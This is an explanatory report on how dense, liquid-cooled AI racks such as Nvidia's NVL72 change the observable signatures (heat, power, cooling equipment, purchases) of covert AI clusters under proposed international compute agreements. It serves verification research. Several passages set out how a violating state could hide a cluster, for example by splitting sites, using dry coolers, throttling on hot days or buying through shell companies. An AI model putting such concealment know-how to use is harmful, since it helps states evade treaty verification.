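# Rack-scale power density and liquid cooling as signs of a hidden AI cluster

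## What a hidden AI cluster gives away, and why density matters

A data center keeps its computers in racks, metal cabinets about two metres tall. Rack density is the electrical power that one rack draws, in kilowatts (kW). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, reports in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that racks used for other work commonly draw about 10 kW, while Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips, draws over 100 kW. Air absorbs heat too poorly to cool a rack that dense, so operators use direct liquid cooling, in which a coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat out of the rack.

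The change matters for proposed international agreements on AI. An agreement that limits AI training works only if its parties can find covert clusters, which are groups of AI chips that a party runs without declaring them. Outsiders can look for a cluster's signatures, the observable features that distinguish its site from ordinary buildings, such as its machinery, heat, power draw and purchases. Denser racks alter these signatures, and published opinions differ on whether they make a cluster easier or harder to find.

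### Why declared sites are not enough

Researchers have drafted several agreements that would cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides checking such rules into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that declared chips do what their owners report, and that nobody runs undeclared chips, whether in a separate building or inside a known data center. A state that means to cheat will choose the route least likely to be discovered, so putting good meters on the declared chips does little if nobody can find the undeclared ones.

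Nuclear inspection offers a precedent. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts how the International Atomic Energy Agency built its safeguards around declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Governments strengthened the system after Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. The agency did investigate secret sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran, but mainly because intelligence services had tipped it off. Baker also notes that the AI case is harder because centrifuges that enrich uranium scatter particles that instruments can detect from some distance. AI has no obvious equivalent, since running chips give off heat but so does every other electrical machine.

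Detection also has to come before the violator gains a meaningful advantage, as Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, and that period could be short. Analysts measure clusters in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024) that would deliver the same computing speed. One H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents complete 10^25 operations in about a month, and 1,000 complete 10^24 in the same time. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals with legal limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, including both of these totals. One proposal would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s.

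A violator could also split the work across sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider 100,000 H100s spread over 20 sites of 5,000 chips each. They argue that a state could easily afford this even if it cost 30% more than a single site. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that training across many places loses little efficiency. If so, a verifier has to look for sites of a few megawatts (MW, thousands of kilowatts) as well as giant campuses.

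### The heat balance

Almost all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat. A computation stores no energy, and the site sends out nothing but data, which carries a negligible amount. The current that flows through chips, power supplies, fans and pumps ends as warmth in each of them. In steady operation, then:

heat released = facility power = IT power + cooling power + electrical losses

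IT power is what the computers alone use. Facility power also includes what the cooling machinery uses and what is lost in transformers and wiring. A site that runs 10 MW of computers and needs another 3 MW for cooling and losses releases 13 MW of heat, because the electricity that drives the cooling turns into heat too. As a rough estimate, a 10 MW site must get rid of about 10 MW of heat.

Storage can delay the release of heat but not prevent it. An operator would need about 20,000 cubic metres of water, or eight Olympic swimming pools, to hold one day's heat from a 10 MW site if the water warmed by 10 °C, and would have to cool all of it again before the next day.

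Rack density does not change how much heat a cluster produces. Ten megawatts of computers fill 1,000 racks at 10 kW each, or about 83 racks at 120 kW, and the heat is the same. Efficiency does change the heat, and it is easy to confuse with density because a new generation of chips usually improves both. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt grows about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, work that needs 10 MW today would need about 4 MW in two years, and would produce proportionally less heat. Because efficiency varies, a chip count gives only a rough estimate of power. Koopmanschap and Barten give 10,000 H100-equivalents a heat load of about 10 MW, or 1 kW per chip, whereas Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 H100s about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW per chip. Both figures describe H100s and their servers, and newer chips deliver the same number of H100-equivalents for less power.

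The outdoor machinery that releases a facility's heat, called heat-rejection equipment, comes in three main kinds: air-cooled chillers, cooling towers and dry coolers. A chiller is a refrigeration machine that pulls heat out of the building's water. An air-cooled chiller stands outside and blows air over its own hot coils. A cooling tower usually works with an indoor chiller and exposes warm water to the outside air, where evaporation cools it. A dry cooler is a large radiator with fans and no refrigeration, so it works only while the outside air is cooler than the water. An operator beside a river or the sea can also release the heat into that water.

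### What a verifier can observe

The verification literature has proposed ways to look for each signature, and Wasil and colleagues pair every method with a way to defeat it.

| Signature | Method | Works that list it | Possible evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and heat-rejection equipment | Satellite and aerial photographs | Baker; Wasil and colleagues; Scher and Thiergart; Baker and colleagues; Harack and colleagues | Build underground |
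| Heat | Infrared images | Wasil and colleagues; Baker and colleagues | Pump the heat into a large body of water |
| Electricity use | Grid data, meters | Wasil and colleagues; Scher and Thiergart; Harack and colleagues | Put the site inside a power plant |
| Purchases | Customs, bank and supplier records | Baker; Wasil and colleagues; Baker and colleagues | Shell companies, older chips |
| Staff | Whistleblowers, interviews | Wasil and colleagues; Scher and Thiergart; Baker and colleagues; Harack and colleagues | A small and secretive organisation |

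Heat can be detected without an infrared sensor. Baker mentions a cruder test from nuclear work, looking in winter for roofs where snow does not build up.

Few of these authors would rely on physical signatures alone. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, supplier records and public information as supplements, because a determined state can get around each of them. They add that evasion leaves its own traces. For example, a state that hides a data center under water may have to hire one of the few companies that have built there, and that company's employees can talk. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips from the factory than search for the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as clusters shrink, the search for hidden capacity will fail sooner than the other parts of a control regime. They also caution that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research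 does not reflect. How small a cluster those agencies can find is unknown.

Rack density barely comes up in this discussion. Koopmanschap and Barten's tables of measures from eight proposals have no row for density or for purchases of cooling equipment. Scher and Thiergart give liquid cooling one short paragraph. The closest heading in Harack and colleagues' report, which runs to more than 160 pages, is for a one-page appendix on "chip density controls". Baker comes closer by proposing to monitor purchases of the equipment that data centers need, which could include cooling parts.

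### Base rates and false alarms

A signature is useful only if few ordinary buildings have it. Its base rate, meaning how common it is among those buildings, determines how many false alarms a search produces.

Suppose a country has 100,000 commercial buildings, ten of which contain covert clusters, and all ten have a central chiller plant. In the United States, about 3% of commercial buildings have central chillers, according to the survey data in Koopmanschap and Barten. If the share is similar in this country, a verifier who flags every building with a central chiller plant will find the ten clusters along with about 3,000 hospitals, hotels and offices, so roughly one alarm in 300 will be real. Flagging packaged air-conditioning units, which can cool a very small cluster, would produce about 43,000 false alarms, because 43% of American commercial buildings have them. If all ten clusters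 had a feature found in only one ordinary building in 10,000, there would be about ten false alarms, and inspectors could visit all twenty sites.

Combinations of features are better evidence of a hidden cluster than single features. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that 43% of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3% of smaller ones. By their estimate, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres, so a large array of towers beside a building that small would stand out. The argument is sound, but it depends on the array being large, because the 3% includes buildings with cooling towers of any size and amounts to 30,000 of every million small buildings.

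Electricity use presents the same difficulty. Computers in steady use draw power day and night with little variation, unlike an office, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines do too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States alone and an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. A steady 10 MW load therefore narrows the search but does not identify an AI cluster.

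### Two claims about density

One argument that density helps concealment is that dense racks take up less floor space. An NVL72 rack occupies about half a square metre, so 83 of them cover some 40 square metres before aisles and pumps, while 1,000 ordinary racks would cover 500. The 83 racks would fit in a corner of a warehouse or an existing data center. Scher and Thiergart concede that liquid cooling "might be distinct" but expect a state to find it "relatively easy to hide the differential in cooling infrastructure", meaning the difference between an AI site's cooling and that of an ordinary data center. They also note that some powerful chips can run on air cooling, so a violator who thinks liquid cooling would expose the site can choose a lower density and spread air-cooled chips over more floor.

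Epoch AI draws the opposite conclusion. Large fans and air conditioners can often cool an ordinary data center, but they are not enough at high density, so the operator has to place large cooling machines outside, where satellites can photograph them. Rows of such machines surround the buildings at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Dense racks also need parts that few other buildings use, and each purchase leaves a record with a supplier. One such part is the coolant distribution unit (CDU), which uses a pump and a heat exchanger to pass heat from the racks' liquid loop to the building's water.

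Much of this disagreement arises because the authors have clusters of different sizes in mind. Abilene will draw about 1,000 MW, and nobody is trying to hide it. The clusters that worry Scher and Thiergart draw about 6 MW each, which is below the roughly 10 MW at which satellite detection is reliable, according to published work.

The heat balance also weakens both arguments. Abilene needs so many cooling machines chiefly because of its total power. A gigawatt of 10 kW racks would release as much heat, but from far larger buildings. For a small cluster, however, denser racks save space without reducing the total heat. Ten megawatts from a 2,000-square-metre building is 5 kW per square metre of floor, about five times the intensity of midday sunshine. In a building ten times as large, it would be 0.5 kW per square metre. The smaller building has little roof or wall area to release the heat,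 so its operator needs either outdoor machines large enough for the full 10 MW or a river to carry the heat away.

Special parts are useful evidence only while they remain rare. Epoch AI describes liquid cooling as normal practice in modern AI data centers, so a verifier can use an order for coolant distribution units to tell an AI data center from an office block, but not a covert AI data center from a declared one. To find a covert one, the verifier would have to match orders against a list of declared sites and look for equipment that belongs to none of them.

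## Inside Nvidia's 120 kW rack

Nvidia announced the GB200 NVL72 in March 2024. The rack holds 72 Blackwell graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the AI computation, and 36 central processors that feed them data. *Hardware*, part of Nvidia's documentation for its own version of the rack, describes 18 flat drawers, called compute trays, that each hold four GPUs and two central processors. Nine switch trays route data between GPUs. Eight power shelves convert the building's alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts, and a metal bar at the back of the rack distributes it to the trays.

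Several server makers sell the same design. Supermicro's version is 2.24 metres tall, 0.6 metres wide and 1.07 metres deep, so it covers 0.64 square metres of floor. TechRadar puts the weight at 1.36 tonnes, about that of a family car.

### Why 72 chips share one rack

The largest AI models are too big for one GPU, so operators divide them among many. In one common method, each GPU computes part of every layer of the neural network, and all the GPUs must exchange results before the next layer can start. If the exchange is slow, expensive chips sit idle. Nvidia gives this as the reason for the rack in a post about donating its design to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, previously joined at most eight of them, at 900 gigabytes a second each. In the NVL72 it joins all 72 at twice that speed, 36 times as fast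 as a 400-gigabit Ethernet link.

Copper wire carries signals that fast only over a short distance. Optical fibre reaches further, but it needs a transceiver at each end to turn electricity into light and back. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at the launch that transceivers and signal-restoring chips for these links would have used 20 kW per rack. *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) quotes the remark and counts 5,184 copper cables in the finished design. Copper therefore saved about a sixth of the rack's power, but every GPU had to be close enough for the cables to reach.

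The 27 compute and switch trays form a stack only about 1.2 metres tall. *Case Study*, a talk by one of Nvidia's mechanical engineers (Norton, 2025), reports that a slimmer standard tray took roughly 120 mm off that height and improved the signal. *GTC 2025 recap* (Lockwood, 2025) concludes more generally that the more GPUs a designer can put within reach of copper, the more AI output each kilowatt yields.

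The density is mostly a result of cable length, and saving floor space is a side benefit. A small installation may not need such dense racks. Patel and Nishball say that anyone who wanted just one of these racks would do better to buy ordinary eight-GPU servers.

### How much power the rack draws

Published ratings for the GB200 version run from 120 to 135 kW. Nvidia gives about 120 kW, GIGABYTE gives "up to 130 kW" in *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, the server maker HPE gives 132 kW, and Supermicro gives an operating range of 125 to 135 kW. Some of the difference is probably rounding, and some comes from equipment that varies by maker, such as drives and network cards.

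The makers also report different measures of power. Thermal design power is the sustained heat that the cooling system must be able to remove, while peak power is what the rack may draw for short periods. For the GB300 NVL72, a later version with Blackwell Ultra GPUs, HPE lists a thermal design power of 132 kW and a peak of about 155 kW, and recommends busways (the overhead power rails that feed the racks) with capacity for 192 kW.

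Some of the 132 kW figures in circulation may describe the limit of the rack's power supply instead of the chips' consumption. The rack's eight power shelves can deliver 33 kW each, or 264 kW in total, but Nvidia fits twice as many as the rack needs so that it keeps running if half of them fail. Half of the shelves can deliver 132 kW, which is the figure Supermicro lists as the shelves' total power.

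The choice between 120 and 135 kW per rack makes little difference to an estimate of a site's size. Ten megawatts of IT power would run 83 racks at 120 kW or 74 at 135 kW, which is roughly 6,000 or 5,300 GPUs. Confusing installed capacity with consumption causes a larger error. If an operator follows HPE's advice, busways with 10 MW of capacity serve 52 GB300 racks, which together draw about 6.9 MW. An analyst who saw only the electrical equipment and assumed 132 kW per rack would estimate 76 racks, nearly 50% too many.

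### The share that air still carries

Liquid cools the rack's GPUs, central processors and switch chips, and fans cool most of the rest, including the drives and power supplies. HPE divides the GB200's 132 kW into 115 kW for liquid and 17 kW for air, which makes the liquid share 87%. For the GB300, Lenovo's product guide gives a liquid-to-air split of about 90 to 10, while a separate Lenovo page lists 118 kW for liquid and 18 kW for air.

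The remaining 17 kW is more heat than an ordinary 10 kW rack produces in total, and 83 racks would release about 1.4 MW into the room's air. The building therefore needs conventional air cooling as well as liquid cooling. HPE also offers a rear-door heat exchanger, a radiator mounted on the back of a rack that transfers heat from the exhaust air to water.

### From the chip to the outside air

Heat from the chip passes into a metal plate attached to it, called a cold plate. Liquid coolant absorbs the heat as it crosses the plate, then leaves the tray through a coupling at the back. For its newest racks, Nvidia specifies a coolant of three parts water to one part propylene glycol, an antifreeze.

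Cool liquid reaches the trays through a manifold, a vertical pipe that runs the height of the rack. A second manifold collects the warm liquid. The couplings connect by themselves when a technician slides a tray into place, so nobody has to attach hoses behind a running rack.

The warm liquid then flows to the CDU, where it transfers heat to the building's water through thin metal walls. Because the two never mix, dirt from the building's pipes stays out of the narrow channels in the cold plates. The building must supply water a few degrees colder than the coolant the racks require. GIGABYTE rates this difference, called the "approach temperature", at 4 °C for its CDUs.

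Supermicro sells a 250 kW coolant distribution unit (CDU) that fits inside a rack and a 1.3 MW CDU that stands in the row beside it. HPE allows at most eight racks on a CDU of the larger size, so a cluster of 83 racks would need eleven. The building's water loop carries the heat from the CDUs outdoors to a chiller, cooling tower or dry cooler, or to a river. In an article on cooling, Nvidia also lists a system that pumps refrigerant instead of water to outdoor heat exchangers, and recommends it for small sites and places short of water.

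An operator can also leave out the building's water loop. Supermicro offers 180 and 240 kW units that transfer the coolant's heat directly to the room's air, for "facilities without cooling tower and water supply". AMAX (2024), another server maker, sells an NVL72 with a cabinet beside the rack that does the same. This could appeal to a covert operator with one or two racks in an existing computer room, because it avoids the pipework. But the heat stays in the building, so the operator needs a large ventilation or air-conditioning system to remove it. In a sealed room of 1,000 cubic metres, 120 kW would warm the air by about 6 °C a minute if the walls and contents absorbed none of the heat.

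### Why air fails

The flow that a cooling system needs follows from how much heat the fluid can hold:

flow = power ÷ (density × specific heat × temperature rise)

Air has a density of about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, and warming one kilogram by 1 °C takes about 1,005 joules. If air enters the rack at 25 °C and leaves at 40 °C, it warms by 15 °C. To remove 120 kW, it must flow at 120,000 ÷ (1.2 × 1,005 × 15), or about 6.6 cubic metres a second.

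The front of the rack measures about 1.3 square metres. If it were completely open, the air would pass through at 5 metres a second. But trays of electronics are mostly solid, and if only a third of the front were open, the speed would be about 15 metres a second, which meteorologists class as a near gale. Colder air could flow more slowly. At 2 cubic metres a second, the air would warm by 50 °C, so it would have to enter at −5 °C to leave at 45 °C. Nvidia names the same two alternatives, air below freezing or air at near-gale speed, but doesn't show the calculation.

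Nvidia rates its air-cooled DGX B300 server at 14.5 kW and an airflow of 1,350 to 1,500 cubic feet a minute with the fans at 70%. At full power the server would warm that air by 17 to 19 °C, close to the 15 °C in the example. Eight such servers use 116 kW and move more than 5 cubic metres of air a second, so fans can evidently supply the flow, but only because the air has more room to get through. Each server is ten rack units tall (a rack unit is 44.45 mm), so eight need 80 units, while the whole NVL72 has 48.

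An air-cooled chip needs a tall metal heat sink with fins, and the NVL72's compute trays, each one rack unit high, have no space for one above their four GPUs. Doubling the airflow through the same gaps would also take roughly eight times the fan power.

For the same volume and temperature rise, water carries roughly 3,500 times as much heat as air. One kilogram of water, about a litre, absorbs 4,186 joules for each degree it warms. With a rise of 10 °C, removing the 115 kW that HPE assigns to liquid takes 115,000 ÷ (4,186 × 10), or about 2.75 litres a second. A pipe 5 cm across can carry that at about 1.4 metres a second. Glycol in the coolant lowers its heat capacity somewhat, so the real flow is slightly higher.

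Liquid cooling solves the problem only inside the rack. Unless the operator uses a river or evaporates water, the heat must still pass into outdoor air, where the same formula applies. To remove 10 MW with a 15 °C rise in air temperature, outdoor fans must move about 550 cubic metres of air a second, the same amount that 83 air-cooled racks would have needed indoors. The cooling equipment can be as large as necessary outdoors, but satellites can see it there.

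### Warm water and the outdoor machines

The appearance of those outdoor machines depends on how warm the coolant is allowed to be when it enters the rack. If the rack needs colder water than a dry cooler can provide in the local weather, the operator has to add a chiller.

For the GB300, Lenovo gives a water temperature of 10 to 35 °C and says that chillers "may not be required". Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, can take coolant at up to 45 °C, which leaves at roughly 55 °C, according to Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. Coolant this warm still works because a running chip is hotter, and the cold plate carries heat away well enough to keep the chip within its temperature limits.

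The table gives the highest outdoor temperature at which a dry cooler alone could provide enough cooling. It uses GIGABYTE's 4 °C gap for the CDU and assumes another 10 °C gap between the building's water and the outdoor air. A bigger dry cooler could work with a gap smaller than 10 °C.

| Coolant entering the rack | Water the building must supply | Warmest outdoor air without a chiller |
|---|---|---|
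| 30 °C | 26 °C | 16 °C |
| 35 °C | 31 °C | 21 °C |
| 45 °C | 41 °C | 31 °C |

With coolant at 30 °C, an operator in most climates would need chillers for much of the summer, while at 45 °C an operator in northern Europe would hardly ever need them. Nvidia compares the Scottish Highlands with Phoenix, Arizona, and Ali Heydari, who directs its data-center cooling, says that some climates might require chillers for "maybe 1% of the year". These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but the arithmetic supports them for cool places.

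One percent of a year is about 88 hours. A chiller that runs for only 88 hours takes up as much ground as one that runs all year, so an ordinary operator in a hot region would still install a visible row of them. A covert operator could instead buy no chillers and slow the computers down on the hottest afternoons, with a negligible loss of computing time.

Cooling with warm water also reduces other signatures. Nvidia estimates that a conventional site with cooling towers uses about 2.6 million gallons of water per megawatt each year. For 10 MW, that is about 270 cubic metres a day, enough to stand out in a water utility's records. A closed loop with dry coolers uses almost no water and produces no vapour plume. The site also draws less electricity, because it doesn't need chillers. In the earlier example of 10 MW of computers with 3 MW of cooling and losses, removing them could eliminate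 a good part of the 3 MW.

Coolant that leaves the rack at 55 °C is also warm enough to heat homes and offices, which Nvidia presents as an environmental benefit. A covert operator could dispose of the heat through a town's existing heating network, although demand falls in summer and the heating company would know where the heat came from.

A site that uses dry coolers is still visible, because they rely on moving air without help from evaporation and so have to be large. An analyst who searched only for chillers or cooling towers could miss such a site or misjudge its power, so analysts would also have to learn to recognise banks of radiators. Blackwell racks also still need some ordinary cooling. Lenovo limits the air entering its compute trays to 35 °C, so on a hot day the 10% or so of heat that goes into the room may require a chiller even when the liquid loop does not.

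### What the building must have

A GB200 rack weighs 1.36 tonnes and stands on 0.64 square metres, a load of about 2.1 tonnes per square metre. HPE lists the GB300 rack at 3,300 pounds (1.5 tonnes) with coolant, which raises the load to 2.3 tonnes per square metre. Engineers commonly design office floors for around a quarter of a tonne per square metre. Aisles between the racks spread the load, but an upper floor in an office block would probably still need strengthening. A thick concrete slab laid on the ground, as in many warehouses and factories, suits the racks better. Nvidia also had to strengthen the rack itself with over 100 pounds of steel, mainly because pushing all the connectors together creates 6,000 pounds of force.

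Each rack needs an unusual amount of power. HPE's eight shelves each take a separate heavy cable from the overhead busway. TechRadar, citing the hardware site Serve The Home, reports that many data centers can supply at most 60 kW to a rack, half of what an NVL72 needs. An operator hiding a cluster in an older data center would have to rebuild the room's electrical distribution or leave much of the floor empty.

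The pipework is equally distinctive. Supply and return pipes run above the racks or under the floor, and GIGABYTE's larger CDU connects to the building's loop through five-inch fittings. The water must meet published quality limits, so the operator needs filters and chemical treatment. HPE sells a station for filling the racks with coolant. Nvidia builds leak detection into the rack because a leak could reach equipment worth millions of dollars.

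Hardly any of this is visible from outside. Inspectors can see the reinforced floors, busways and coolant pipes only once they are in the building, though a verifier could also learn about them by questioning the contractors. An inspector who finds five-inch chilled-water pipes and 192 kW power feeds in a supposed warehouse has good reason to ask what they are for, even if the racks are gone.

The engineering has also become easier to obtain. Nvidia and Vertiv, a maker of power and cooling equipment, have published a standard design for a 7 MW cluster of GB200 racks, which they say cuts installation time by up to half. The covert sites in Scher and Thiergart's scenario draw about 6 MW each, so a state planning one could start from that design instead of working out the power and cooling itself, though it would still have to buy the equipment.

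### Vera Rubin and Kyber

Two successors raise the density further. The first, the Vera Rubin NVL72, keeps the 72 GPUs per rack and the same basic frame. Nvidia began shipping it in August 2026, according to HotHardware's report on the company's results that month. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for 227 kW per rack. Manish AI, a personal blog and a weaker source, gives a range of 187 to 227 kW, which suggests that Supermicro planned for the upper end. Electronic Design's *Taking the Data Center to the Next Level* describes a liquid-cooled power bar rated at 5,000 amperes. At about 50 volts, that bar would carry 250 kW, which is consistent with the 227 kW figure.

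Liquid cools every component in Vera Rubin servers, which have no fans. The water therefore also carries away the kind of heat that a GB200 rack releases into the room's air, 17 kW per rack. An operator in a cool climate could do without a separate air-cooling system for the racks and reject nearly all their heat through dry coolers. Supermicro packages the racks in units of 16, with 1,152 GPUs and a 5 MW power envelope. The 16 racks have a combined rating of 3.6 MW, and the rest presumably covers storage, networking and cooling. One unit would be too small for published satellite methods to work reliably.

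The second successor, Kyber, is a rack design for a later chip, Rubin Ultra. Nvidia announced in March 2025 that it would need 600 kW per rack and arrive in the second half of 2027, Fierce Network reported, so in October 2026 the figure is still a plan. Lockwood saw one on display. Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA GTC 2025 Unveils Revolutionary Chips, Systems, and Optical Networking* confirms that the rack requires liquid cooling, as the flow formula would predict. Cooling it with air would take 33 cubic metres a second, compared with about 14 litres a second of water warming by 10 °C. Nvidia is also moving from 50 volts to 800, because 600 kW at 50 volts is a current of 12,000 amperes, which would require an impractical amount of copper. At 800 volts, the same power needs only 750 amperes.

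Ten megawatts would power 83 of today's GB200 racks, 44 Vera Rubin racks at 227 kW each, or 17 Kyber racks. If Kyber racks are no wider than GB200 racks, they would take up perhaps 40 square metres less floor space, not counting aisles, but the site would still have to release the same 10 MW of heat.

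## The same compute built four ways

Comparing clusters with the same total compute separates the effects of density from those of better chips. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents can complete 10^25 operations in about a month. An operator could build one from air-cooled servers with eight H100 chips each, air-cooled servers with eight of the newer B200 chips each, NVL72 racks, or Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which spreads 384 slower chips over 16 racks.

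### Counting chips, racks and megawatts

Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 gives 1,979 teraflops (trillion operations a second) on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. That figure assumes "sparsity", a regular pattern of zeros in the neural network that lets the chip skip half the work. Most training runs have no such pattern, so the realistic "dense" figure is half that, about 989.5 teraflops. Ten thousand H100s therefore provide 9,895 petaflops (a petaflop is 1,000 teraflops), which each of the other builds has to match.

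Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kW, so 1,250 servers draw 12.75 MW. Nvidia's design guide for H100 clusters (2023) recommends four servers per rack and advises against more, so the servers fill 313 racks at 40.8 kW each. Every 32 servers also need two racks of network switches, storage and management computers, which adds 78 racks for the whole cluster. In the guide's example of a 127-server cluster, this other equipment adds 1.16 kW per server at peak. At that rate, the IT power for 1,250 servers is 14.2 MW, so Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100s is low.

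The B200 server draws up to 14.3 kW and performs 36 petaflops on 8-bit numbers without sparsity, according to Nvidia's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026). If it runs at half that speed at 16 bits, as the H100 does, the operator needs 550 servers. Nvidia compares large H100 and B200 clusters on the same 400-gigabit network, so another 1.16 kW per server for switches and storage is a reasonable guess. The B200 server is also taller, at ten rack units against the H100 server's eight, according to Nvidia's user guide. At three per rack, the servers fill 184 racks and draw up to 43 kW in each, close to the density of the H100 build. Two per rack would need 275 racks, and four would need 138.

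For the other two builds, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* lists 16-bit speed and "all-in" power side by side: 180 petaflops and 145 kW for an NVL72, 300 petaflops and 559 kW for a CloudMatrix. The 145 kW exceeds the makers' ratings of 120 to 135 kW, presumably because it includes the rack's share of the wider network. The arithmetic is then:

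- H100 servers: 10,000 ÷ 8 = 1,250 servers; 1,250 × 11.36 kW = 14.2 MW
- B200 servers: 9,895 ÷ 18 = 550 servers; 550 × 15.46 kW = 8.5 MW
- NVL72: 9,895 ÷ 180 = 55 racks; 55 × 145 kW = 8.0 MW
- CloudMatrix: 9,895 ÷ 300 = 33 systems; 33 × 559 kW = 18.4 MW

The NVL72 build needs 55 computing racks, plus another 31 for switches and storage if these take up as much room per chip as in Nvidia's H100 guide. It also needs seven CDU cabinets, because HPE's limit is eight racks per large CDU.

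Floor area is harder to estimate. Nvidia's guide recommends racks 0.8 metres wide and 1.2 metres deep, with a cold aisle of at least 1.22 metres and a hot aisle of at least 0.91 metres, so a rack and its share of the two aisles take 1.8 square metres. Real halls also contain passages, cooling units and electrical equipment. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* gives about 1,000 square metres for 160 cabinets of a later Huawei system, or 6.25 square metres each, and the table uses that larger figure for every build. The table also adds 30% to IT power to get facility power, as in the earlier 10 MW example.

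| Build | AI chips | Racks, including support | Hall floor | IT power | Facility power | Outdoor cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 10,000 | 391 | 2,440 m² | 14.2 MW | 18.5 MW | Chillers or cooling towers |
| B200 servers | 4,400 | 219 | 1,370 m² | 8.5 MW | 11.1 MW | Chillers or cooling towers |
| NVL72 | 3,960 | 93 | 580 m² | 8.0 MW | 10.4 MW | Dry coolers in cool climates, otherwise chillers or towers |
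| CloudMatrix 384 | 12,672 | 528 | 3,300 m² | 18.4 MW | 24.0 MW | Depends on whether air or liquid cools the chips |

The CloudMatrix total leaves out storage and the switches that would link the 33 systems, so its rack count and floor area are somewhat low.

### The chip saves power and the rack saves floor

Moving from H100 servers to NVL72 racks cuts IT power by 6.2 MW. Replacing the H100s with B200s in the same kind of air-cooled server accounts for 5.7 MW of the saving. Moving from those B200 servers to NVL72 racks saves the other 0.5 MW, which is smaller than the uncertainty in the ratings. This second step also cuts floor area by more than half, from 1,370 to 580 square metres.

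The B200 server and the NVL72 both have Blackwell chips and use nearly the same amount of electricity per H100-equivalent, but the B200 server's racks have a third of the power density.

The 30% overhead is an assumption, and liquid cooling probably needs less overhead than air cooling. Suppose the air-cooled sites need 40% on top of their IT power and the NVL72 site needs only 15%, because it can use warm water and rarely runs a chiller. Facility power is then 19.9 MW for the H100 servers, 11.9 MW for the B200 servers and 9.2 MW for the NVL72 racks. The chip still accounts for three-quarters of the saving. The other quarter comes mostly from the warmer coolant, which an operator could also use at a lower density.

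Even the saving in floor space is smaller than the rack ratings suggest. An NVL72 draws about three times as much power as a rack of four H100 servers and delivers nearly six times the computing. But switches, storage and coolant pumps do not shrink in proportion, and in this example they make up 38 of the 93 cabinets. The NVL72 hall is therefore about a quarter the size of the H100 hall.

### Does the choice of precision matter?

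H100-equivalents measure a chip's speed relative to an H100's, and that speed depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. Developers have trained large models mostly at 16 bits and increasingly at 8. They use 4-bit numbers mainly to run trained models, though Blackwell's support for them may change that.

Nvidia's B200 has a dense 8-bit speed of 4,500 teraflops, 2.27 times the H100's 1,979, which is the same ratio as at 16 bits. The comparison with Huawei's chip is harder because its computing units support 16-bit formats and INT8, which stores whole numbers, but not FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format on Nvidia's chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a technical paper on the system, claims that INT8 is about as efficient as FP8. If a treaty accepted that claim, and the chip runs INT8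 at twice its 16-bit speed, the operator would still need 33 systems. If the treaty counted only floating-point arithmetic, Huawei's chips would have to run at 16 bits, and matching the H100s would take 66 systems and 37 MW.

The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so its fastest comparable setting is 8 bits, while Blackwell doubles its speed again at 4 bits. Counted at these settings, 10,000 H100-equivalents shrink to 275 B200 servers or 28 NVL72 racks. It would also be reasonable to define equivalence by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its stored data, since bandwidth often limits how fast a model produces text. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, a B200 server 64, an NVL72 rack 576 and a CloudMatrix 1,229.

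| Basis for an H100-equivalent | H100 servers | B200 servers | NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, or 8-bit with INT8 accepted | 14.2 MW | 8.5 MW | 8.0 MW | 18.4 MW |
| 8-bit, floating point only | 14.2 MW | 8.5 MW | 8.0 MW | 36.9 MW |
| Lowest precision each chip supports | 14.2 MW | 4.3 MW | 4.1 MW | 18.4 MW |
| Memory bandwidth | 14.2 MW | 8.1 MW | 8.6 MW | 15.7 MW |

All figures are for IT power. In each row, the air-cooled B200 servers and the NVL72 racks are within about 6% of each other, and the B200 servers need slightly less power when matched on memory bandwidth. Density therefore saves little power under any of these definitions, but the absolute figures depend on which one is used. For the same legal limit, a verifier would be looking for a Blackwell site half as large if the agreement were written in terms of 4-bit speed rather than 16-bit speed.

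Sparsity can introduce an error of the same size. The B200 datasheet lists 72 petaflops with sparsity and 36 without it. Anyone who compared the larger number with the H100's dense speed would estimate half as many servers as the operator needs.

### What air cooling costs a violator

Blackwell chips can be air-cooled. Supermicro, like Nvidia, sells an air-cooled server that holds eight B200s, and Supermicro's *SYS-A22GA-NBRT* (2026) lists up to 19 fans for it. Large clusters can use air cooling too. Nvidia's performance projections include a training cluster of 4,096 such servers with 32,768 chips, more than seven times the size of the example.

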